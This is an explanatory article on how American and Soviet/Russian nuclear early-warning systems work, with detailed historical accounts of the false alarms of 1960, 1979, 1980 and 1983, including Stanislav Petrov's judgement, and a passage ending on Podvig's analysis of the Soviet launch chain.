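# AI in nuclear early warning and the risk of false alarms

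## How does a nuclear early-warning system work?

A nuclear early-warning system detects a missile attack while the missiles are still in flight and reports it to the people who could order a response. The United States and Russia built the largest of these systems during the Cold War. Both rely on satellites that detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, radars that track the missile, computers that process the signals, and command posts where officers judge what the signals mean. The United States treats early warning as part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn leaders, support their decisions and carry their orders. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) cites an estimate of 250 systems in American NC3.

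An early-warning system can make two kinds of error. A false alarm is a report of an attack that isn't happening, and a missed attack is a real one that the system doesn't report. Both depend on the detection threshold, which is how strong a signal must be before the system reports it. Lowering the threshold reduces missed attacks but increases false alarms, and raising it does the opposite. No threshold eliminates both errors, because real launches and harmless events sometimes look the same to the sensor.

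Governments may also get strategic warning, which is evidence from agents, intercepted messages or photographs of bases that suggests an attack is coming. It can arrive hours, days or longer before the attack starts. Launch warning comes from sensors that have detected a missile already in flight, and it leaves only minutes to respond.

Most American rules for handling launch warning are secret, and two documents supply much of the public detail. The first, *Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), is a description of the system that two senators wrote for the Senate Armed Services Committee after two false alarms in June 1980. The second is Strategic Instruction 534-16, a 111-page rulebook that US Strategic Command, the headquarters responsible for American nuclear forces, issued in September 2011 and released in censored form in 2018.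 *Analysis of USSTRATCOM Strategic Instruction 534-16 “Missile Warning and NUDET Detection Operations”* (Hayes, 2026) examines the instruction point by point ("NUDET" is short for nuclear detonation). Hayes cautions that newer rules may have superseded it and that much of the equipment may have changed. The basic arrangement was still in place in December 2022, when the U.S. Space Force (2022) still assigned its warning units to the Integrated Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment system, which the 2011 instruction governs.

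### From launch to the command post

If Russia launched a land-based intercontinental missile at the United States, the missile's engines would burn for the first few minutes, and the exhaust would glow in the infrared. Satellites would detect the launch "within minutes of liftoff", according to *The United States’ Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations* (Cortino and Murphy, 2026). The American early-warning satellites form the Space-Based Infrared System, which the military began to deploy in 2011 to replace satellites from the 1970s. Some stay over one region of the Earth in geosynchronous orbit, and others follow long elliptical orbits. Replacements for these satellites are also planned, but the contractor delayed the first launch to 2026.

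A control station at Buckley, in Colorado, turns the satellite signals into event reports. It sends each report by two routes at once, a fast everyday route that would not survive an attack and a slower backup that is more likely to survive. When both copies arrive, a computer at the receiving end deletes the duplicate so that one missile does not appear as two.

After the engines stop, the warhead coasts through space and there is no exhaust left to detect, so radars take over. Ground radars cannot detect a warhead until it rises above the horizon, whereas satellites can detect a launch almost anywhere on Earth, as PBS's *False Alarms in the Nuclear Age* explains. According to the 2011 instruction, the main American radars are at Clear in Alaska, Cape Cod in Massachusetts, Beale in California, Thule in Greenland and Fylingdales in England. These radars also track satellites and orbital debris,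 so they regularly detect objects that move somewhat like missiles.

Hart and Goldwater describe what would happen if an enemy fired missiles from land and sea together. Satellites would report both sets of launches. Coastal radars would pick up the submarine-launched missiles within minutes, and northern radars would pick up the intercontinental missiles several minutes after that. A land-based missile would take about 30 minutes to reach its target. A missile from a submarine close to the coast could take far less, and it could destroy many of the ground sensors and command posts before the land-based missiles arrived, so officers would have all their instruments only for the first few minutes.

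A warning can leave only minutes to respond. One night in October 1979, a radar in Oregon picked up a spent rocket body about to fall out of orbit and generated a report of a missile launched from a submarine. Colonel William Odom, an aide to the national security adviser, took the call at four in the morning. He wrote afterwards that he had wondered "how to use the remaining four or five minutes", in a message included in the National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom’s “Chilling” Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022).

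### Detection, discrimination and notification

Strategic Command's instruction divides warning into three roles. Detection means picking out a missile launch or nuclear explosion from satellites known to be in orbit and from background noise such as the aurora, solar glare and interference. Discrimination means working out whether the event threatens the United States or its interests, using features such as the missile's location and azimuth (compass heading). Notification means sending the result to the command centres by computer or voice, including who, what, when and where.

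Telling a threat from a harmless launch depends a good deal on information that sensors don't provide. A launch that the United States or Canada has planned in advance counts as a domestic event, and Strategic Command sorts these launches beforehand by how likely the sensors are to detect them and whether they could become reportable. Small research rockets have their own category, for launches that the sensors might detect but are not expected to. A missile threat is any missile event that could endanger North America and its coastal waters, Hawaii, American forces or allies. When the launching state has given no notice, officers rely on the track on their screens and what they know of that state's habits.

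Strategic Command writes in its instruction that each role's relationship to its "anomalous report rate" can be adjusted, but "the anomalous report potential can never be eliminated". For detection, this seems to mean that operators can move the threshold but cannot find an error-free setting. Yet a few lines later, the definition of detection lists "eliminating anomalous event reporting" as part of achieving the best performance. Hart and Goldwater had described the same difficulty three decades earlier, calling the balance between missed launches and irrelevant signals "a continuing problem". Other things in the atmosphere and on the ground give off infrared signals like a missile's, so a system sensitive enough to miss no launch also picks up much that is irrelevant.

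Computers already do much of the sorting, and early warning has used plenty of automation for decades. In 1980 the system compared each infrared signature with signatures recorded from earlier Soviet missiles. Saltini, Mishra and Reiner (2025) write in *Nuclear Command, Control & Communications (NC3)* that current practice is similar. The system automatically generates an alert when the processed data exceed a preset limit, for example by showing a large heat signal or a ballistic path, and other software then calculates trajectories, points of impact and the time left.

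Machine learning is one way of building such software. An engineer collects many recordings of launches and of other things, and an algorithm adjusts the program's internal numbers until it separates the two sets well. In a conventional detector, the engineer decides what a launch looks like and writes that description into the program. A trained detector typically produces a score for how much a signal resembles a launch, and somebody still has to choose the score at which it raises an alert.

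### Confirming an attack with two kinds of sensor

The main American safeguard against a false alarm is dual phenomenology, which the Congressional Research Service defines as drawing on "two independent information sources using different physical principles", such as infrared satellites and radar. The satellites detect hot exhaust, and the radar detects solid objects by their echoes. Sunlight on a cloud may resemble exhaust, but it gives no echo of an approaching warhead. A falling rocket body, like the one over Oregon, does return an echo, but no satellite will have detected a launch a few minutes earlier. Both sensors can be wrong at the same time, but harmless events like these seldom cause both to report the same missile.

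That protection takes time, because radar cannot confirm a satellite's report until the missile comes over the horizon. For the first minutes of a land-based attack, the satellite provides the only evidence. Coverage is also limited. Strategic Command rates its infrared and radar systems separately, and rates each one green once it covers 75 per cent of the area from which a threat could come. A green system can therefore leave a quarter of that area uncovered, and the second kind of evidence may never arrive for an attack from there.

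Accounts differ on what happens before confirmation. Saltini and colleagues write that in the United States an alert is triggered only when at least two independent sensor systems have detected a possible threat. This seems to conflict with the Senate report, in which the satellites start the warning process by themselves and a single radar was enough to bring senior officers into a conference in October 1979. Perhaps Saltini and colleagues mean a more formal alert, or the practice has tightened since. At least on the evidence from 1980, one sensor could set people and aircraft moving, and the second helped to decide whether they went further.

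Stereo coverage is a different kind of check, in which two infrared satellites observe the same exhaust plume from different angles. This allows operators to locate the missile in three dimensions and classify it more reliably. For regional warning, the instruction allows operators to rate their coverage of an area as green only if two satellites can observe all of it. A second angle may well expose a reflection that shines toward only one satellite. But both satellites measure heat, so a source that burns like a rocket will look like a rocket from both angles.

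### The conferences and the president

Attack assessment is the step after detection, when a commander judges whether an event is an attack, who is being attacked and how large the attack is. The commander of NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, makes this judgement for North America and gives the official assessment to the American president and the Canadian prime minister (DeGering, 2016, *What is NORAD's Role in Military Cyber Attack Warning?*). Regional commanders report on attacks against American forces and allies in their own areas. If the responsible commander is out of action, Strategic Command takes over.

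In the arrangement that Hart and Goldwater described, officers reached that judgement through an escalating series of telephone conferences. The first was the Missile Display Conference, which linked the duty officers at four command posts: NORAD, the Pentagon's command centre, its alternate site in Maryland, and Strategic Air Command, which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Defensive Watch* recounts that NORAD's command director questioned the sensor sites while the line was opening. Missile Display Conferences were routine, and officers held more than 1,600 of them in 1979. Most ended when the NORAD commander judged that there was no threat.

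If he thought a threat possible, a Threat Assessment Conference followed, bringing in more senior people such as the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who could order first steps to protect the forces. A Missile Attack Conference would bring the president onto the line only if the threat persisted. As of October 1980, nobody had ever convened a Missile Attack Conference.

In March 1980, a Soviet training exercise led to a Threat Assessment Conference, the middle level of alert conference. Soviet submarine crews had fired four missiles from the Kuril Islands, north of Japan. The computed "fan" for one of them, the area where it might land, included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon. According to a White House memorandum that the National Security Archive has published, the conference opened at 21:32. Strategic Air Command had changed its readiness two minutes earlier, and the aircraft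 that would carry the president in a nuclear war had begun to roll. The conference closed five minutes later because the missiles' points of impact were in Kamchatka, on Soviet territory. The sensors had detected the launches correctly, and the only uncertainty was in discrimination, or judging whether they were an attack.

The 2011 instruction refers to "National Event" and "National Threat" conferences, which appear to have replaced these calls. It also requires sensor crews to read their reports aloud over the telephone in a set format if the data lines or central computers fail. Hayes thinks a passing reference to "walkers" probably means that staff also move between consoles to compare what different screens show.

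### Faster and looser warning in a theatre of war

The instruction requires warning of missiles that threaten the American homeland to be timely, accurate, continuous and unambiguous, with "little room for error". It calls this "strategic missile warning", but "strategic" here does not refer to warning from intelligence. Hayes finds the repeated insistence on "unambiguous" striking. He argues that real-world information is normally degraded, and that a system designed on the opposite assumption is likely to be misleading, if not "delusional".

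Warning works differently for a theatre, meaning a region in which American forces are operating. Short-range missiles arrive so soon that troops need the report at once if they are to take cover. Commanders have therefore adopted "assured" warning, the instruction's term for putting the fastest possible report ahead of an unambiguous one and accepting "the increased likelihood of false event reports". This is sensible in a theatre because a false alarm takes only a few minutes of a soldier's time, while a missed warning may be fatal.

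Strategic Command's definitions of error in theatre warning also tend to treat a missed missile as more serious than a false alarm. A "false report" concerns an event that did not happen or did not meet the criteria for release, and the crew must cancel it immediately with a data message and a voice call. Under the instruction, a crew's failure to report a genuine missile counts as "mission failure".

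In peacetime, an operator must take two separate actions to release a missile report, such as pressing the release button twice. Unlike the two-person rule for nuclear weapons, this safeguard lets one operator perform both actions. It protects against accidental release but not against an operator misreading the data. In a crisis or in wartime, the site commander may reduce the requirement to a single action, removing the safeguard when false reports would do the most harm.

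Theatre warning matters for nuclear war because it shares equipment with homeland warning. The same satellites supply both, and the control station at Buckley sends theatre reports down one network and homeland reports down another. A single U.S. Space Force unit, Delta 4, runs both missions. The instruction uses the term "event mistyping" for reporting a theatre missile as a homeland one, or the reverse. Hayes fears that a regional error could now spread through a centralised system in seconds. He gives no example of this happening, and the strict rules for homeland warning are partly meant to prevent it, but the shared equipment makes his concern reasonable.

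### The Russian system

Russia's system has the same main parts, but its radars are now stronger than its satellites. *History and the Current Status of the Russian Early-Warning System* (Podvig, 2002) describes a network of radars and satellites built to warn Soviet strategic forces of an American missile attack. Podvig's online overview *Early warning*, updated in 2026, lists working radars at ten sites around Russia and one in Belarus. Satellite data go to two control centres, one south of Moscow and one in the Far East, and then to a command centre at Solnechnogorsk.

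The satellites are the weak point. Russia began launching its current type in 2015 and has launched six, out of a planned constellation of ten. The overview counts four that may have been working in January 2026. Even that may be generous, since orbital data from the end of 2025 pointed to only one satellite that was not showing clear signs of failure. Russia has never leaned on satellites as heavily as the United States does, so gaps in orbit do not leave it blind. They do mean that the first sign of an attack may come from a radar, after the missile has already covered part of its course, and that no earlier infrared report may exist against which to check it. (China, with less Cold War equipment to replace, runs a simpler system than either, as Saltini and colleagues note.)

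### Launch on warning

The danger of a false alarm depends on what a government is ready to do before it learns the alarm is false. Launch on warning means firing missiles after detecting an attack but before it lands. The rationale is that American land-based missiles sit in fixed silos, where an enemy's first strike might destroy many of them. Launching before the explosions could avoid that loss, but the president would have to decide whether to start a nuclear war based only on the sensors and the officers reading them.

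The 2011 instruction lists both "force survival" and "force employment" among the decisions that warning supports. An error in force employment is far more serious because nobody can call back a ballistic missile, whereas steps to protect the forces are mostly reversible. In June 1980, bomber crews ran to their aircraft and started the engines, then shut them down when the report proved false. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, missile crews went to their highest alert during the November 1979 alarm and a command aircraft took off without the president. Both responses were reversed within minutes.

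Launch on warning also requires a government to decide whether to fire its silo missiles before they are hit, and so without the best evidence it could have. American satellites carry sensors that detect nuclear explosions, and the instruction requires commanders to assess every reported explosion. A nuclear explosion on American soil would leave very little doubt that the missiles were real. A country whose submarines or bombers can survive a first strike can wait for that proof.

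The usual safeguards on nuclear weapons do not cover a launch ordered in response to a false alarm. Cortino and Murphy describe the American requirement as "always/never", meaning that the weapons must always be available when the president orders their use and must never be launched by accident or without his authority. A launch in response to a false alarm could technically meet this requirement, because the president's order would be genuine and the crews would carry it out correctly, even though there was no attack.

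American officials have long replied that people would keep a false alarm from leading to a launch. In 1980 the defence secretary, Harold Brown, assured President Carter in a memorandum, later reported by Time, that the automated parts of the system might occasionally give misleading indications but that there was no chance of an irretrievable action based on ambiguous computer data. Hart and Goldwater came to much the same view, since trained staff judged the data at every step and only they could order a response. This assurance is reasonable when the data are ambiguous, as when one screen shows missiles and the next shows none. It offers much less protection against a false alarm in which every screen shows the same attack, because the officers on the conference call would then have little reason to think the data ambiguous.

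## What caused the American false alarms of 1960, 1979 and 1980?

In October 1960 a new American radar detected the moon and generated a missile warning. In November 1979 simulated attack data reached live warning screens, and in June 1980 a faulty computer chip put wrong numbers into routine messages. The 1960 alarm began with a sensor, but in 1979 and 1980 the satellites and radars worked normally and the errors arose in the computers that processed and relayed their reports.

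### October 1960: the moon over Greenland

In 1960, the radar at Thule, Greenland, picked up "echoes from the moon" and generated a report of a missile attack, according to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), a collection of declassified records with commentary. Officers quickly understood that the report was false. The radar was part of the new Ballistic Missile Early Warning System, which could give about 15 minutes' notice of an attack.

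A radar measures distance by timing its echoes. An echo from a missile 4,000 kilometres away returns in about three hundredths of a second, while one from the moon takes about two and a half seconds. By then the radar has sent out many more pulses. If the computer matches the moon's late echo to a recent pulse, it will place the moon a few thousand kilometres away, where a missile might be. This is probably how the error arose. The radar had detected a real object, but the system misidentified it.

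Popular accounts often say that the computer rated the attack 99.9 per cent certain. The Archive's account, which draws on a once top-secret history of American command and warning systems, doesn't include the figure, so it is safer to treat it as unconfirmed. If a computer did produce it, the number probably measured how well the echoes matched a model of incoming missiles, not the chance that the Soviet Union had attacked.

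The Archive's account also mentions no movement of forces and does not give the alarm's length. Whoever dismissed the radar report had no second kind of sensor to check it against, because the United States was still preparing to deploy its infrared warning satellites at the end of the 1960s.

### 9 November 1979: simulated missiles on live screens

On 9 November 1979, NORAD's screens in Cheyenne Mountain, Colorado, showed a mass missile attack. In a report on the alarm to President Carter, enclosed with Odom's *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), Defence Secretary Harold Brown wrote that the display showed over 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. A headline on a later National Security Archive posting puts the total at 1,400. The system passed NORAD's warnings on automatically, so the same picture appeared at Strategic Air Command and in the Pentagon's command centre.

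According to official documents, the simulated attack behind the 1979 alarm was there to test 427M, a new computer system NORAD was developing. Defense Secretary Harold Brown called the data a "test attack scenario", and the State Department told NATO allies that part of a test tape had gone out by mistake and that the operator wasn't to blame. Newspapers, relying on Pentagon briefings, reported that a NORAD employee had loaded a training tape into the computer by mistake, and that version is still common. There may well have been a tape, but the documents don't support the story of an employee who picked up the wrong one.

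How the test data crossed into the live system remains unexplained. NORAD set up a review board, which ran its last test in February 1980. Lieutenant General James Hartinger, NORAD's commander, then told the head of the Air Force, in a letter published by the National Security Archive, that the board could not reproduce the failure. He left open whether a person, a computer or both had caused it. NORAD officials told Senator Gary Hart that they had foreseen the danger of having test data near the live system and had asked for a separate computer for testing, but their superiors refused for "lack of funds".

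NORAD alerted its interceptors, and ten fighters and the president's airborne command post took off. Brown told Carter that nobody had activated any nuclear-armed aircraft or ordered a higher alert for any American nuclear force. This contradicts the Union of Concerned Scientists' account, in which missile crews went on alert and bomber crews boarded their planes. Brown wanted to reassure, but he was reporting within days to the president who commanded those forces, so his version is more credible.

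Officers resolved the alarm by checking data directly from the sensors. The warning satellites and some radars sent their data to the other command posts as well as to NORAD. Within a minute, according to Brown, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon had noticed anomalies that a real mass attack could not have produced. The satellites and radars were working, but the satellites had detected no launches matching those on the screen, and the radars had detected none of the 200 submarine missiles. The check worked because the simulated data had entered the system after the point where the direct lines from the sensors branched off.

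The officer in charge at the Pentagon convened a Threat Assessment Conference, whose members judged the attack spurious less than six minutes after the first alarm. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* reports that the test data were on the live side of the system for three minutes and that, eight minutes after the data appeared, NORAD assessed that no attack was under way. According to the Archive's headline, NORAD concluded after eight minutes that an "attack was underway", but this contradicts both accounts and seems to be missing a "no".

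The reassurance did not reach Moscow. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, wrote to Carter five days later that the alarm was "fraught with a tremendous danger". American officials replied in December that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshal Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the Americans could hardly blame the Soviets for worrying. He wrote that such alerts were "not a rare occurrence" and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

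Brown had told Carter that a repeat was no longer possible, because nobody could now connect the test computer to the main system without warning everyone concerned. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *NORAD False Events* (1980) records that test data still passed as real twice the following March. On 5 March a computer at a new radar site on the west coast treated a simulated missile as a real one. On 6 March somebody at a satellite ground station in Australia set a switch wrongly during a test. No forces moved in response to either event. A general was supervising each test, and all the participants in the 6 March test had 72 hours' notice and an open telephone line. Brown's new rule had ensured that people knew a test was in progress, but it had not kept test data out of the live system.

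### 3 and 6 June 1980: the chip that wrote twos

At about 2:26 in the morning of 3 June 1980, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles heading for the United States. Eighteen seconds later the number rose, and it soon reached 200. After six minutes the display showed 2,020 land-based missiles. The Pentagon's screen showed nothing for twelve minutes, then 200 missiles, and soon afterwards 220 land-based missiles that had supposedly already landed. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), a memorandum from Brown to Carter, gives this sequence. NORAD's own screen never showed any missiles.

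The fault was in a small computer called a multiplexer, which put NORAD's finished analysis into messages for the other command posts. NORAD sent these messages continuously to check the lines, even when it had nothing to report. Each had the same format as a real attack warning, with zeros in the spaces for the numbers of missiles. A failing chip changed some of the zeros to twos. Hart and Goldwater found that both the zeros it changed and the command posts that received the altered messages were random.

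The false missile count depended on where the twos appeared. A two in the last place meant 2 missiles, a two in the hundreds place meant 200, and twos in the thousands and tens places meant 2,020. One command post could receive an altered message while another received the correct one, and the next message might have twos in different places. Engineers identified the faulty chip as a 74175, a common type that stores four binary digits. In the usual computer codes for numbers, 0 and 2 differ by a single binary digit, so one faulty output could turn a 0 into a 2, which may be why no other wrong digit appeared.

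Two features of the design let the error through. The routine message already had the form of an attack warning, so a single wrong digit could turn it into one. Nobody at NORAD could see what the multiplexer was sending, because the data reached NORAD's own screen by another route. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, blamed "insufficient software checks on outgoing missile warning messages" in *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981). A program that compared each outgoing message with its source data would have found a two in the message where the data had a zero.

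Strategic Air Command telephoned NORAD, whose staff said that they had no sign of any launch. Following the rules, Strategic Air Command's duty controller had still sent crews to their bombers and tankers to start the engines within two minutes of the first false display. Brown (1980) told Carter in *False Missile Alerts* that any missile warning, however unlikely, had to raise the bombers' alert because they no longer stayed in the air in case of attack but waited on the ground. None of the bombers taxied or took off. The president's command aircraft taxied into position and held there, according to a fact sheet in the National Security Archive's collection.

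One aircraft, the Pacific Command's airborne command post, did take off. The duty officer at the Pentagon had convened a Threat Assessment Conference, partly to make sure everyone knew there was no attack, but under standing procedures such a conference also signaled the command post to prepare for launch. It took off after NORAD's commander had confirmed that there was no threat, and it stayed in the air for several hours.

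Hart and Goldwater list three reasons why the command posts decided within minutes that the data were false. The sensors had detected nothing, the numbers did not follow the pattern of a real attack, and the numbers differed from one command post to another. The last two clues existed only because the fault was random. If it had sent every command post the same believable attack, the officers would have had to rely on the sensors alone.

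Although the officers recognised the error early, the conference did not end until 32 minutes after the first false display, and the bomber alert ended a minute later. Hart and Goldwater noticed "an air of confusion" even after everyone had agreed that the data were wrong. They asked whether the staff could have dealt with a real attack if stray data had come just before it. Brown told Carter that he was determined that repeated false alarms should not lead people to ignore a real one.

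A smaller alarm on 28 May had shown a false count of 2,020 missiles at Strategic Air Command for six seconds. After 3 June, NORAD installed software to recognise the error and ran its computers in the same configuration to try to find the source. The error came back at 3:38 p.m. on 6 June, and the new software failed to stop it. Strategic Air Command's screen showed 2,000 land-based missiles, and its crews started their engines again. This time NORAD quickly reported that it had no confidence in the displays, and the alert ended after 17 minutes. The GAO lists the 6 June alarm as a Threat Assessment Conference, but the White House's *Another False Tactical Warning of a Missile Attack* (1980), a memorandum from the same day, records that officers kept it below that level.

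The evidence that the multiplexer was at fault is strong, since the same equipment produced the same error more than once. The evidence against the 46-cent chip itself is a little weaker. Four separate analyses ruled out the silver tarnish on its pins as a cause, and in July Brown told Carter that NORAD had been unable to make the chip fail again in tests. An intermittent fault may well behave this way, but without a repeat failure NORAD could not be sure that replacing one chip would solve the problem.

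### The night call to Zbigniew Brzezinski

A widely repeated Cold War story comes from one of these alarms, though it is not certain which. Robert Gates, a former National Security Council staff member who later became defence secretary, told it in his 1996 memoir as Zbigniew Brzezinski, Carter's national security adviser, had described it to him. Brzezinski's aide Odom called him at three in the morning to report that 250 Soviet missiles were on their way. Brzezinski decided to wait for confirmation before waking the president. Odom called back to say the number was 2,200. Brzezinski did not wake his wife, because he expected everyone to be dead within half an hour. He was a minute from telephoning Carter when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems had reported no launches.

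Gates wrote that somebody had put exercise tapes into the computer, which points to 9 November 1979, and the National Security Archive gave that date in 2012. Several details fit 3 June 1980 better. The June alarm came in the early hours in Washington and lasted half an hour, long enough for three calls, while the November alarm was over in six to eight minutes and officers began to doubt it within the first minute. The false numbers on 3 June also climbed from the hundreds into the thousands. Another headline from the Archive's later posting quotes Odom on that night's conference: "I Monitored the Call Last Night – Eerie".

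The story is also easy to confuse with Odom's own four o'clock call in October 1979, about the rocket body over Oregon. That call concerned a single missile, and Odom described it to Brzezinski afterwards, which suggests that Brzezinski had not been involved. Gates was repeating another man's recollection more than 15 years later, and he may have attached the explanation for one alarm to the story of another. The call to Brzezinski is plausible, but June 1980 is at least as likely a date as the traditional November 1979.

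### What the inquiries found and what NORAD repaired

The GAO concluded that the alarms of November 1979 and June 1980 had been preventable and attributed them to procedural errors and the missing software checks. However, it warned that cases in which a sensor detects something real but misleading, such as a falling rocket body, could happen again because no system can cover every exception.

Hart and Goldwater were also concerned about how the Air Force bought and managed its computers. NORAD planned the system in 1968 but did not bring it into use until 1979, and the senators blamed purchasing rules that were the same as those for payroll machines. The GAO found no evidence that these rules had caused the false alarms or the delays. It blamed the delays on divided management, with eight contractors under four Air Force offices, and on an order to use standard military computers that did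 not suit NORAD's work. Scott Sagan, a Stanford professor who studied the alarms, argued that by blaming a cheap chip or a wrong tape, defence officials avoided admitting that they had designed parts of the command system badly. The rejected request for a test computer supports his argument, because NORAD had identified that weakness before it caused an alarm.

The most expensive repair was the separate computer that NORAD had originally wanted. The Air Force spent $16 million on an off-site test facility in Colorado Springs, with equipment that worked like the system inside Cheyenne Mountain but had no electrical connection to it. Engineers could now test new software, including under heavy load, without affecting the live system. Officials approved the purchase in under two months instead of the usual 12 to 18. The facility began work on 29 September 1980, and NORAD expected it to be fully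 operational by March 1981.

In response to the June fault, NORAD first switched to a backup computer that did not use the multiplexer. It then changed the routine message to report only the state of the line, with no spaces for missile numbers. A new program checked each message as it was prepared to confirm that the output matched the input, and a new display showed NORAD's staff what the other command posts were receiving. An alarm now sounded at NORAD if the system sent a real attack message.

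Engineers also added a cyclic redundancy check, in which the sending computer calculates a short code from the contents of a message and the receiving computer repeats the calculation. If the two codes differ, the message changed in transit. The check can only catch errors that occur after the sending computer calculates its code, so it has to calculate the code before the message reaches any equipment that might corrupt it.

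Procedures also changed. The command posts kept a telephone line open to one another so that officers could quickly dismiss a false display. Budura's *3/6 June False Indications* (1980), a NORAD briefing paper, records that Strategic Air Command would now send crews to their aircraft only after NORAD had expressed confidence in the warning or the command's direct lines from the sensors supported it. This removed the most disruptive effect of the June alarms, but in a real attack the bombers might lose some of their few minutes of warning.

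Hart and Goldwater wrote that the June alarms had in no way brought the United States close to nuclear war. But GAO officials told Congress in 1985 that American forces had come "uncomfortably close to premature reactions". According to the summary in GAO's *Tactical Warning and Attack Assessment System*, they also reported that false events had continued despite NORAD's repairs. Bruce Blair, a scholar of nuclear command, wrote in the early 1990s that warning system failures had continued after 1980 but had not led to any alert of the forces.

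## What happened in the Soviet false alarm of 1983 and the Norwegian rocket alert of 1995?

In September 1983, Soviet satellites gave a false warning of five American missiles. In January 1995, a Russian radar detected a rocket carrying scientific instruments, and the warning system apparently identified it as a missile from an American submarine. In both cases, the sensors had detected something real, unlike in the American alarms of 1979 and 1980.

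Written evidence about the 1983 false alarm and the 1995 rocket alert is scarce. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, warns that documents on Soviet nuclear accidents hardly exist, so historians depend on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Much of what people repeat about the two events comes from later retellings.

### 26 September 1983: sunlight over Montana

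The satellites belonged to a system called Oko, Russian for "eye". The Soviet military accepted it for service in December 1982, and by Podvig's count seven satellites were working in September 1983. Each followed a long elliptical orbit between about 1,200 and 32,000 kilometres above the Earth. Once a day it reached its highest point over northern Europe, from where the American missile fields appeared almost at the edge of the Earth's disc. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) explain in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that this angle made missiles easier to detect, because a rising missile soon cleared the edge of the Earth and its hot exhaust stood out against black space.

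The low angle also reduced the reflected sunlight that reached the satellite. Rocket exhaust glows most strongly at the infrared wavelengths that water vapour and carbon dioxide emit, and Forden and colleagues believe that the designers tuned the detectors to those wavelengths. The same gases in the cold lower atmosphere absorb them, so the long stretch of air near the Earth's edge would block most of the sunlight reflected from the ground or a low cloud. The air would also hide a missile until it had climbed 10 to 15 kilometres, or 30 to 40 at the longer of the two likely wavelengths. The designers therefore gave up roughly the first minute of a missile's flight in return for fewer false alarms.

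Shortly after midnight in Moscow on 26 September, the satellite Cosmos 1382 was near its highest point, over northern Europe. Malmstrom Air Force Base in Montana, the main American missile field, lay on a straight line between the satellite and the sun. Forden and colleagues think there were scattered high clouds over Malmstrom that day. High clouds lie above most of the air that would absorb the light they reflect. In this alignment, they could also act as mirrors and send far more light toward the satellite than they would by scattering it in all directions. The system reported one launch, then four more as other clouds caught the light.

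The sun's alignment can be calculated, but the role of the clouds is an informed guess, though other evidence fits it. A military commission reportedly found that the software had wrongly processed the signal in difficult lighting conditions. The next year, the Soviet Union apparently began keeping a backup warning satellite over the Atlantic to observe the American missile fields from a second angle. The sun lines up in this way only near the equinox, and this was the system's first September in service.

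### What Stanislav Petrov reported, and why

Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was the officer in charge that night at Serpukhov-15, the satellite command centre south of Moscow. A computer program had classified the signal as a launch without any human judgement, a feature that the system's designers were particularly proud of. When the number of launches rose, the program raised its warning to "missile attack". Popular accounts often say that the computer also gave the alarm its highest reliability rating. Podvig's account, which draws on the journalist David Hoffman's 2006 interview with Petrov, includes no such rating. It describes grades based on the size of the attack, such as a single target, a group of targets or a massive launch. If the computer did also rate the alarm's reliability, that rating deserves the same caution as the 99.9 per cent figure in the story of the 1960 moon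 alarm.

Petrov's crew checked the equipment and the software and found no malfunction, since nothing had broken. They also had a picture from the satellite's sensors, and nobody could find a missile on it. The picture came from the same satellite as the alarm, not from a second kind of sensor, but it let the crew judge the data without the program that had misread them.

Forden and colleagues estimate that ground radars could give Soviet leaders as much as 15 minutes' warning, and that the satellites were meant to extend this to perhaps 30. The radars would therefore have detected nothing for roughly the first half of a real attack. Physics Today lists the lack of radar detections among Petrov's reasons for doubt, but it could not have been much evidence against an attack when the alarm began, because real missiles would not yet have been high enough to detect.

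Petrov had other reasons to doubt the alarm. Relations with the United States were very tense, partly because NATO was about to deploy new missiles in Europe, and Soviet intelligence was already collecting signs of a feared first strike. Even so, he thought an attack was unlikely without a preceding crisis. He also expected a real American attack to involve far more than five missiles, and he knew that false alarms happened and that the system was new. He telephoned the command post of the early-warning army, the next level up, and reported that he judged the alarm to be false.

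Petrov's judgement was sound, but it depended partly on the size of the false attack. If the clouds had caused the system to report hundreds of launches, he could not have argued that nobody starts a war with five missiles, though he would still have had the satellite picture and his doubts about the new system.

Petrov contradicted a computer that his superiors trusted while, by his own later account, they seemed to be calling him for more information. Forden and colleagues are therefore unfair to him when they write that he "took no action". After the false alarm, the military set up a high-level commission that reported to the defence minister, who had what a semi-official history calls a "stern conversation" with the system's chief designer. Investigators also examined Petrov's conduct. He believed they wanted to make him a scapegoat so that nobody would have to admit the military had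 rushed a flawed system into service.

### Did Petrov save the world?

In popular accounts of the 1983 alarm, Petrov alone prevented a computer error from starting a nuclear war. More sober writers also treat the danger as serious. A study by Chatham House, a British foreign-policy institute, counts the alarm among "previous cases of near nuclear use", and PBS, drawing on Forden, includes it among four occasions when missile crews came close to launching.

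Podvig disagrees. In a post for the Russian Nuclear Forces Project (2022), a website that he runs, he praises Petrov's decision but argues that it probably did not prevent a war. He adds that, as far as he knows, Petrov never claimed that it had. According to Podvig, a launch would still have required all of these steps:

1. The command post of the early-warning army, and above it the main command centre of the Air Defence Forces, would have had to treat the alarm as real.
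2. The General Staff, at the top of the military, would have had to do the same. Its duty officer would then have called the country's leaders on a secure network called Kavkaz. The call probably had to include the general secretary of the Communist Party, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.
3. These leaders would have had to agree to send a "preliminary command". In peacetime the Soviet forces were physically unable to carry out a launch order, and this command would have connected the system so that an order could get through.
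4. The General Staff would have waited for confirmation of the attack, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory.
5. The leaders would have had to order the launch. They might have chosen not to, even after a single explosion, if they thought it an accident.

The alarm apparently travelled automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff, so Petrov's report came after the alarm and helped his superiors interpret it, but did not determine whether they heard of it.

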